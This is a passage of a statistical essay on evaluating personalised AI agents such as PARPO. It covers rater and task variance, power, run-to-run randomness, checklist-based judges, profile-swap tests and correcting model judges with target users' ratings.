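Hiding the systems' names doesn't hide differences in their writing style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat systems had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts. PARPO and SkillRL are harder to tell apart because both are built on Qwen models, but Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could detect differences even between adapted versions of one base model. Changing the wording weakened these differences but did not remove them.

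People are probably worse than a trained classifier at recognising which system wrote an answer. But an expert can be influenced by a system's style without knowing its name. Suppose that after three tasks she notices that one of the four answers always ends with a table of prices, and she likes it. Her other 17 scores for that system may partly repeat this first opinion. Calling PARPO "System A" throughout would show her which answers came from the same system, while new random labels for each task would make this harder to work out. The PARPO paper doesn't specify which method the researchers used. They could have checked whether the experts recognised a system by asking them afterwards to pick out its answers. With four systems, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

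Style may also explain why two studies of blinded model judges disagree. Chae and colleagues found no preference for a judge's own story selections after they accounted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Ansari and colleagues had eight judges rank medical answers, and all eight favoured their own. Only the medical answers contained the models' own prose, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind the story selections 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. So a recognisable source may not be enough to cause the bias, although the two tasks differed in many other ways.

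Blinding does not affect decisions the researchers made before scoring began. They chose the tasks and the rival systems, and two of the four systems had training that the others lacked. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows how much the mix of tasks matters, using the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The agent averages 35% if the first task comes up three times as often as the second, and 65% if the proportions are reversed.

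Hiding the system's name also gives the expert no new information about Jordan Carter, so a perfectly blinded expert can still be wrong about what Carter wants.

### Every expert scores the same tasks

The study's ratings are crossed, meaning every rater scores the same tasks. If each of the 15 experts compared PARPO with one rival on all 20 tasks, each measure would have 300 score differences. These differences are not independent, because 15 come from each task and 20 from each expert.

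Write the difference that expert r sees on task t as

dₜᵣ = δ + aₜ + bᵣ + eₜᵣ.

Here δ is the true average lead, aₜ is how much this task favours PARPO compared with other tasks, bᵣ is how much this expert favours it compared with other experts, and eₜᵣ is everything else. An expert's general strictness doesn't appear because it lowers both systems' scores and disappears in the subtraction. With T tasks and R raters, the variance of the average difference is

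σₐ²/T + σ_b²/R + σₑ²/(TR).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured lead and the true one. Nobody has published the three standard deviations for the PARPO study, so the table uses invented values of 0.7 for tasks, 0.4 for raters and 0.9 for the rest.

| Tasks | Raters | Variance from tasks | Variance from raters | Remaining variance | Standard error |
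|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.0245 | 0.0107 | 0.0027 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 150 | 0.0245 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.0025 | 0.0107 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |

Ten times as many experts would reduce the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.16, and no number of experts could bring it much lower, because the 20 tasks would still be the same. Having ten times as many tasks instead would reduce it to 0.12.

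An analyst who treated the 300 differences as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.07. A test using this figure would find a significant difference between two equally good systems nearly half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and sentences and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

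The "fallacy" in their title goes back to a 1973 paper by Clark. According to the psychologist Katie Wolsiefer, researchers who ignore variation between test items can generalise to new participants only if those participants see the same items. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend a statistical model that treats both participants and items as samples. The formula above does this for experts and tasks.

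The number of experts can limit a study more than the number of tasks if the experts disagree strongly about which system they prefer, as they may when the measure is subjective. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised p-values, so differences looked less certain. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

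The problem is more obvious with the four model judges. With the same invented standard deviations, four judges and 20 tasks give a standard error of 0.27, and 200 tasks reduce it only to 0.21. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that error bars which leave out the choice of judge become more misleading as items are added, because the bars shrink while the error from the judges remains. In Messing's example of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Much of that may come from differences in how strict the judges are, which would cancel out in a comparison between two systems.

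*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners, recommends leaving out the judges' variance only when the scores are meant to describe the judgements of one particular panel. The claim "These four models preferred PARPO" can therefore leave it out, but the broader claim "Good model judges prefer PARPO" needs the larger standard error that includes it.

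### Fifteen experts and twenty tasks answer different questions

A sign test counts how many comparisons each system wins, regardless of the size of each difference. If two systems are equally good, each comparison is like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often chance alone would produce so many wins.

Suppose that all 15 experts gave PARPO a higher average than SkillRL. If each expert were equally likely to favour either system, all 15 would favour PARPO in only one of every 32,768 studies on average. That result would be strong evidence that most similar experts reading the same answers would also favour PARPO (at least 82% of them, with 95% confidence).

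The experts' unanimity is much weaker evidence about new tasks. If the experts always agreed perfectly, the other fourteen would add nothing to the first, and they would be unanimous in every study, including one where the two systems were equally good and PARPO had merely been lucky with its 20 tasks.

To test whether PARPO's advantage would extend to new tasks, one can average the experts' scores within each task and count the tasks that PARPO won. The one-sided p-value would be 0.058 if it won 14 of the 20 and 0.021 if it won 15, so a single task could move the result across the usual threshold of 0.05. Without results per task, readers of the PARPO paper can assess how well the experts agreed but not whether PARPO would do better on new tasks, which matters more for future use.

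The same distinction applies to repeating the study. Fifteen new experts who read the same 80 answers would probably choose the same winner, which would look like a successful replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should also use new but comparable test items, and often more of them.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty better than a p-value, but the usual formula works badly with so few tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If PARPO won 19 of 20 tasks, that would put its true win rate between 85% and an impossible 105%. If it won all 20, the interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty.

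Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in a real 20-question test of tool use. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples. With 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85% for 14 wins, from 53% to 89% for 15, and from 84% to 100% for 20. The intervals for 14 and 15 wins are very similar, even though only 15 wins passes the significance test.

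Most of the failures that Bowyer and colleagues describe involve answers that are either right or wrong. Average ratings from 15 experts vary more smoothly, so the usual method should work better for them, particularly with the t distribution, which widens the interval for small samples. With 20 tasks, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.09.

### The smallest lead that 20 tasks can detect

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Miller's formula for the number of tasks can be written as

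n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference per task and δ is the true lead. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

If s is 0.8, a study with 20 tasks can detect a lead of about 0.5 points. Detecting a lead of 0.2 points takes about 125 tasks, because halving the lead to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. The calculation treats the experts as fixed, so a claim about experts in general would need a somewhat larger lead or more tasks.

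On the automatic ETAPP test, PARPO's lead over GPT-4o for personalisation was about 1.6 points, but its lead over SkillRL was only 0.20 for the smaller versions and 0.14 for the larger ones. If the experts' scores behaved similarly, 20 tasks would be more than enough to detect the lead over GPT-4o but far too few to detect the lead over SkillRL. Detecting a true lead of 0.14 would take about 250 tasks. The comparison with SkillRL matters because it is the most informative about PARPO's method.

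With 20 tasks and a true lead of 0.2, the study would find a significant difference only about 20% of the time. A measured lead would have to be at least 0.35 to count as significant, so a study this small would either miss a modest improvement or exaggerate it.

Comparing the systems on the same tasks makes a difference between them easier to detect, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared effect. If the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. In Miller's example, with scores between 0 and 1, detecting a lead of 0.03 takes 969 questions, far more than twenty. The calculation seems to use the wrong variance, 1/9 instead of the 1/12 implied by its assumptions, but correcting this would only lower the number to 727.

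Before testing their judges, Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 119 pairs of observations to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 90% power. They used 620 questions. At 80% power, 20 tasks can detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations.

### Another attempt might get another score

Each system in the PARPO study answered each task once. If SkillRL's product search had worked on a second attempt, its answer about the shopping cart might have been much better.

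Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of luck with 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran each agent ten times with identical settings, and the gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores still varied when they set the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely word every time. Two attempts often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies.

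Chance affects a score on 20 tasks much more than a score on 500. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on the full 500-task test, which is typical of these results, would become about 7.5 points on 20 similar tasks, equivalent to one or two tasks.

The score on a single task can change far more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. On one task, about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An evaluator who ran each model once could have found either one clearly better. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 all three times, which suggests a consistent fault rather than bad luck, and a single run could not have distinguished the two.

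Repeated attempts at each question make the average score less variable, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, questions are marked right or wrong, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across them. Compared with one attempt at each question, two attempts cut the variance of the average by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

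The same holds for the PARPO example. The invented standard deviation of 0.7 for tasks combines lasting differences between tasks with chance variation in a single attempt. Suppose the two contribute about equally, with variances of 0.25 and 0.24. Four attempts at each of the 20 tasks would reduce the standard error from 0.19 to 0.16 at best, while one attempt at each of 80 different tasks would reduce it to 0.13. If experts can read only a limited number of answers, adding tasks is usually better than repeating them, unless the researchers want to know how reliable an agent is on a particular task.

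### Twenty tasks may involve only a dozen users

ETAPP combines 16 users with 50 requests to make 800 tasks. If the researchers drew 20 of them at random, the sample would include about 12 different users and 17 different requests on average. Tasks that share a user partly repeat each other, because an agent that has understood Jordan Carter's taste in shoes will probably also do well when she asks for a bag.

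Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per user and ρ is the correlation between results for the same user. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks they are worth. If the 20 tasks came from five users with four tasks each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5 and the 20 tasks would be worth eight. With the random draw, they would be worth about 13.

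More tasks for the same users can't solve this. At a correlation of 0.5, all 800 ETAPP tasks would provide as much information about new users as 31 independent tasks. More requests from these 16 people could raise that to at most 32. The limit is 16/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it would be higher if the correlation were lower, but for a given ρ, raising the limit requires more people.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of shared sources on real tests. One was a set of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04.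 Nobody knows where ETAPP's users fall between these two, and the answer may differ between measures, since user relevance should depend on the user more than readability does.

The developers could estimate it from PARPO's existing automatic ETAPP scores, which would show whether its lead over SkillRL is similar across users or comes from a few of them. Qiu used earlier results in the same way to predict how much less precise a concentrated test would be. The typical prediction was within a few per cent, though some were off by more than 15%. An estimate from the 20 tasks alone would be much less reliable because most users would appear only once or twice.

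### Three measures and three rivals

The experts scored PARPO and three alternatives on three measures, which makes nine comparisons between PARPO and the alternatives. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. The true figure would be lower because the scores are correlated, but still well above 5%.

A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here nine, giving a threshold of about 0.0056 for each. In a one-sided sign test, PARPO would then have to win at least 17 of the 20 tasks instead of 15. Ansari and colleagues used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with this threshold, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by eight, and so on until one fails. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by naming one main comparison in advance. For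 PARPO, the obvious choice would be user relevance against SkillRL.

The developers also draw on the fact that PARPO's largest gain is on user relevance, and this argument needs its own test. Some measure always has the largest gain, and in a small sample it may be a different one if the study is repeated. Even if PARPO leads significantly on user relevance and not on readability, the two leads may not differ significantly from each other. To check, one would subtract the readability lead from the user relevance lead on each task and test whether the average differs from zero. If these differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap between the two leads would have to be about 0.5 points for 20 tasks to detect it reliably.

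### Uses for a small study

Twenty tasks are enough to detect large effects. If experts saw a lead over GPT-4o close to the 1.6 points in the automatic test, the study would almost certainly have detected it, even after allowing generously for repeated users and unlucky attempts. That lead would still include the benefit of training on ETAPP, which adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove.

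A small study is also good for finding failures, because researchers can read all eighty answers and check the tool calls behind each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unopened shopping cart is one such failure, and a single example is enough to show that it can happen. A fault that affects 10% of tasks has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 tasks, but one that affects 1% has only an 18% chance. An agent with no failures in 20 tasks could still fail on up to 14% of similar ones.

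The study can also serve as a pilot for a larger one. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the judges, prompts and items to see which causes most of the variation. In the safety example, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times would have cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%. For PARPO, the 80 answers and their individual scores would give a first estimate of how much experts and tasks vary. A few repeated attempts would also give an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. The developers could then decide whether to pay for more experts, requests or users.

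## Which designs tie a score more closely to the user?

Adding tasks to the PARPO study would give a more precise estimate of the system's lead on user relevance, but it would not change what the score measures. Tying the score more closely to the user requires a different design, such as replacing one overall rating with specific checks.

### Key-point scoring in ETAPP

ETAPP's judge uses key points. For each request, Hao and colleagues had two graduate students write and check about three points on personalisation and three on proactivity. For example, one point for a request to play music is the user's listening habits at that time of day. Such points name kinds of preference rather than a particular user's preferences, so the same points can be used for all 16 users.

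The judge marks each point from 0 to 2, then gives a final score from 0 to 5, with no formula linking the two. In the jazz example, it gave the proactivity points 0, 0 and 2, a third of the available marks, and a final score of 2 out of 5.

The only proactivity item that earned marks was for considering the time of day, which had already earned marks under personalisation. A checklist can therefore credit one good decision twice, raising both scores.

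### How far the judge's scores differ from people's

Hao and colleagues tested their judge on 96 rollouts, all from GPT-4o, with 16 for each combination of three prompting methods and two ways of providing tools. They used the Bland-Altman method to compare the judge's scores with people's.

This method shows how large the disagreements are, which a correlation does not. Each answer becomes a dot on a chart. Its horizontal position is the average of the two scores, and its height is the difference between them. If the judge gives 4 and a person gives 3, the dot sits at 3.5 across and 1 up. The mean difference d̄ shows whether the judge is too generous or too strict overall. The limits of agreement are

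d̄ ± 1.96s,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. About 95% of the differences fall between these limits if they follow a bell curve.

For proactivity, the mean difference was 0.01 and the limits of agreement were −1.88 and 1.90. On average, the judge scored answers almost the same as people did, but its score for a single answer could differ from a person's by nearly two points on a 0-to-5 scale. The paper labels the range between the limits a 95% confidence interval, which is misleading because the range describes differences on single answers. A confidence interval for the mean difference would run from about −0.18 to 0.20.

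Without key points, the limits of agreement were only moderately wider, at 2.24 points either side of the mean difference instead of 1.89, but the share of scores within one point of the human score fell from 89.6% to about half. If the scores were whole numbers and the differences followed a bell curve, the judge must have scored about 1.5 points too high on average. Key points therefore seem to have reduced the judge's overscoring more than its inconsistency.

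These figures are all for proactivity. Key points also helped with personalisation, which is closer to user relevance, and the appendix plots the differences for it.

Averaging reduces unrelated errors of this size. Over 20 answers, the judge's average would usually be within 0.42 points of the human average, and over 800 answers within 0.07. But averaging can't remove a bias towards a particular system, and this test couldn't have revealed one because GPT-4o, which was also the judge, produced all 96 rollouts. Even if the judge's scores for GPT-4o are accurate on average, its scores for PARPO or SkillRL could still be half a point too high.

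The test also covered only key points written by people. Key points from a model would need their own comparison with human scores.

### Checks with a right answer

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes every check pass or fail. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone belonging to a fictional person, Jordan Avery, and can read a log of 3,051 past events. Each of the 130 requests leaves something out. If Avery asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask a simulated user about the time and the number of guests. The judge receives the one correct value for each missing detail, along with Avery's full profile.

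Some checks cover the action, such as whether the agent made a reservation, and others cover the personal choices within it. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, passed 91.6% of the action checks but only 69.4% of the personal ones, and it passed every check on 47.7% of the tasks. In the PARPO study's shopping-cart request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure to open the cart could look like a failure to understand Jordan Carter, and separate checks would have helped distinguish the two.

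The benchmark also scores the agent's questions. Claude Opus 5 asked for 44.2% of the details that only the user could supply, and 65.8% of its requests for information were necessary. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up any doubts before starting, the share of these details it asked for rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, while the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. The share of fully successful tasks rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, so the extra questions helped, although many were unnecessary. A rater who scores only final answers does not reward good questions, even though asking is often the only way to learn what a profile leaves out.

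Two people checked 50 rollouts each, and the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. They didn't label any of the same rollouts, so this can't be compared with how often two people would agree.

*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that browse the web for fictional users. For example, a user whose history shows a steady taste for mystery novels might ask simply for a book in their favourite genre. The judge decides separately whether the agent reached a suitable kind of page and whether it applied the preference. In another set of tasks, the agent must return to a page the user visited before.

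Three of the researchers checked 100 verdicts of each type. The judge agreed with them on 95% of the verdicts about the kind of page, 97% of those about returning to a page, and 88% of those about preferences. Half of the sampled verdicts were positive and half negative, so chance agreement is 50% and the 88% corresponds to a kappa of 0.76.

Preferences were the hardest of the three to judge, even under a lenient definition that gives an agent credit if either its final page or its reasoning reflects the preference. An agent that notes the user's love of mysteries and then opens a romance novel could therefore get credit for the preference. Read literally, the criteria could even count it as fully successful, because the other requirements are only the right website and the right general kind of page.

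Judges and humans agree much more on these checks than when Zhang, Liu and August had judges rate whole answers, because the checklist already specifies what the user wants. The judge and the human only have to check whether the reservation is for three people at 7:30, so their agreement can't show whether the checklist describes the user correctly.

### What a fixed preference leaves out

Giving every check a right answer means simplifying the users. When the evidence for one of Avery's preferences was weak or mixed, iPrefBench's reviewers changed the stored data until it supported a clear preference. PersonaTrail's software makes a preference permanent the first time it appears. A user who chooses mysteries on a library website must keep choosing them there and can't acquire a second favourite genre.

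PersonaTrail's developers acknowledge that their benchmark omits changing and coexisting preferences. iPrefBench does include ten tasks in which a preference has changed. In one, Avery used to run in the mornings but has recently switched to cycling, so a request to record the "usual morning workout" should start a bike ride. The agents' personalisation scores were lower on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. But each task still has a single right answer, whereas a real person who has switched to cycling might still run when it rains.

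A fixed checklist can also reward the wrong answer. If the museum lover's checklist requires a museum, the plan built around the National Museum passes, although she is tired of going there. A pottery workshop she would have loved earns no points if nobody thought to list it.

Someone also has to decide how much each item matters. ETAPP leaves this to the judge. In iPrefBench, an agent must pass every check to complete a task, so booking a table instead of a seat at the bar fails the task just as booking the wrong day does.

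### Who writes the checklist?

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the checklist. Suppose someone who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish to try. The model first lists what any good answer would need, such as accuracy and completeness, without seeing the user's profile. It then reads the profile, ranks the items by importance to this user and adds any that are missing. Finally, it scores the answer against the revised list. Under its instructions, it must never excuse a factual error because the answer suits the user.

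The profiles led to few new items, but those were important. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 1,986 general items for 200 questions and added only 153 after reading the profiles. About a quarter of the added items were things to avoid, such as fish, while none of the general items were.

The test used questions with four possible answers, one of which a person had marked as satisfactory. With PREF, Llama 3 8B scored that answer highest 92% of the time, and the 70B version did so 97% of the time. When the same models answered the questions directly, with only a reminder to consider the user's preference, they were right 84% and 91% of the time. But leaving out PREF's personalised step made almost no difference to the 70B model's accuracy. The test also can't show whether PREF could choose between two answers that both fit the user's preference, such as two dishes without fish.

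A model that writes a checklist determines which parts of the profile matter. Zhang, Liu and August found that models count many more attributes as relevant than people do, so a generated checklist might require personal details that the user would rather not see.

The target user can write the checklist instead. For *LifeVal*, OpenAI's benchmark of everyday tasks, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had done a task, such as moving flat or finding childcare, several times and had lived with the results for over a year. Participants supplied their own ChatGPT conversations and other files, wrote the request, and listed what a good result would contain. A model judge, GPT-5.6, then scored each item on the list separately for 169 tasks.

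These lists can include details no outsider would know. They also draw on how earlier decisions turned out, which a person can't do when rating an answer before using it. The OpenAI models tested often missed key information in the writers' conversations, and an outside rater might not notice this.

But the writer still makes the list before the agent answers, so a good idea the writer hadn't thought of may get no credit. Reviewers also made sure an agent could complete each task with the information provided. This is fair to the agent, but it excludes wishes the writer never put into words.

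LifeVal's developers argue that even "What should I have for dinner?" has an objective answer if the model knows the user's preferences and recent meals. Those facts would rule out many dinners but would probably leave several that the user might or might not want tonight.

### Does the score change with the user's information?

Any good answer might satisfy a checklist, no matter who the user is. One way to test for this is to change what the agent knows about the user and see whether its score changes.

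*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) does this with 480 tasks on a shopping site, a forum and a map. A user might ask how long it takes to get from one university to another, and the right answer depends on whether she prefers to drive or cycle. A program checks the result, so a judge's taste can't affect it. For three of the six models, the table shows the percentage of tasks each completed with different information.

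| Information given to the agent | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5-mini | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the user | 7.7% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Another user's history | 7.5% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| The user's own history | 15.6% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| A full written profile | 68.3% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| Only the preference that the task needs | 82.9% | 62.9% | 66.9% |

Another user's history helped the agents no more than having no history, so their gains came from information about the user rather than from extra examples of how to use the websites. With the right user's history, the number of tasks Gemini-3-Pro completed rose from 36 to 75. Qwen-3.5-27B's rose from 43 to 53, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers swapped histories between users with the most opposed preferences, so a random user's history might have done less harm.

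A score can depend on the user and still reflect abilities other than personalisation. According to a model judge, GPT-5-mini followed the right preference in 29.8% of tasks, more than any of the other five models. But it ranked fourth in tasks completed, partly because it often failed to operate the websites.

The pattern is even clearer in the PersonaTrail results. Without any history, GPT-5.4-mini reached a suitable kind of page in 79.8% of the simpler preference tasks but applied the user's preference in only 7.7%. With a memory built from the history, the figures were 82.4% and 70.2%. The information about the user greatly changed only the score that should depend on it. If raters in the 20-task study used their scales as intended, removing PARPO's user profiles should likewise lower user relevance much more than question relevance.

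Ning and colleagues varied how much of the user's history the model saw. Showing Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score from 35% to 63% on preferences it could infer, and showing it the full history did not raise the score further. Its score on details that only the user could supply barely changed, as one would expect.

### Scoring an answer for a stranger

A profile-swap test changes the judge's information instead of the agent's, by having it score the same answer beside the user's profile and a stranger's. Take two invented answers:

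| | User's profile | Stranger's profile | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Answer B is more specific to its user, although A has the higher score. A is probably a good answer for almost anybody, and if the judge is right, the user is still better off with it. The drop shows how much of a score depends on the user, and developers should not use it as a measure of quality. An agent trained to increase the drop could do so by leaving out explanations that only a stranger would need.

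Another user may happen to share the user's tastes, so it is better to average scores over several other users. In ETAPP, a judge could score each answer against each of the 15 other profiles.

Some profiles also attract higher scores than others, perhaps because they describe someone easy to please. Suppose two Tokyo plans, one written for a museum lover and one for an anime fan, should each score 4.0 with the intended user's profile and 3.4 with the other profile, but the judge adds 0.5 to any plan it scores with the anime fan's profile. Swapping the profiles then lowers the museum lover's plan from 4.0 to 3.9, a drop of 0.1, and the anime fan's plan from 4.5 to 3.4, a drop of 1.1. The average drop is 0.6, which is correct because the extra 0.5 reduces one drop and increases the other by the same amount.

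Evaluators could check how much of a drop comes from merely naming the user's hobbies by deleting the sentences that mention the user and repeating the test. If answer B's drop shrank from 0.9 to 0.2, most of the original drop came from those mentions. If it stayed near 0.9, the recommendations themselves must suit one person better than the other.

### Correcting the judge with users' ratings

A small number of ratings from target users can correct a judge's average score. Suppose the judge gives a system's answers an average of 4.2. Target users then rate a random sample of these answers, and their ratings average 0.5 points lower than the judge's scores for the same answers. The corrected average is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7.

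Once the judge has scored many answers, the number of user ratings limits the precision of the corrected average, and having the judge score thousands more would barely help. The standard error is roughly s/√n, where n is the number of user ratings and s is the standard deviation of the gap between user and judge. For proactivity in ETAPP, the gap between human raters and the judge had a standard deviation of about 0.96. If s is 1 and the corrected average is 3.7, the margin of error (two standard errors) is ±0.4 with 25 user ratings, ±0.2 with 100 and ±0.1 with 400.

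With a poor judge, the correction can be worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the users' ratings. Suppose the users' ratings and the judge's scores both have variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The variance of the gap is then

2σ²(1 − ρ),

which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. The best correlation between a model judge and the human average in the study by Zhang, Liu and August was 0.38. At that level, the simple correction would be less precise than the users' ratings alone. At 0.88, the figure that RealPref's developers reported for their judge, it would cut the standard error by about half.

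Developers can avoid the problem by giving a weaker judge less weight:

corrected average = U + ρ(J − j),

where U is the users' average for the sample, j is the judge's average for the same sample, and J is the judge's average for all the answers. With a correlation of 0.38, the judge's scores are then worth about 17% more user ratings. That is a small gain, but model scores are cheap.

Comparing two systems requires user ratings for both, because the judge may overrate one more than the other. Suppose the judge gives a second system 4.0 and users rate its answers only 0.1 lower, for a corrected average of 3.9. That puts it ahead of the first system, which fell from 4.2 to 3.7. But with 25 ratings for each system and s equal to 1, the standard error of this 0.2-point lead is 0.28, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

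The ratings must come from the people the answers are for, because ratings from paid strangers would only move the judge's average towards what strangers think. The ratings should also come from many users, since several ratings from one person partly repeat each other. The correction applies only to the average, so the judge's score for any single answer remains as unreliable as before.

LifeVal's task writers are real people, so they could rate the finished answers as well as write the checklists. If an answer passed every item but still disappointed the task writer, that would show the checklist had missed one of their preferences. ETAPP can't use this method because its users are fictional.
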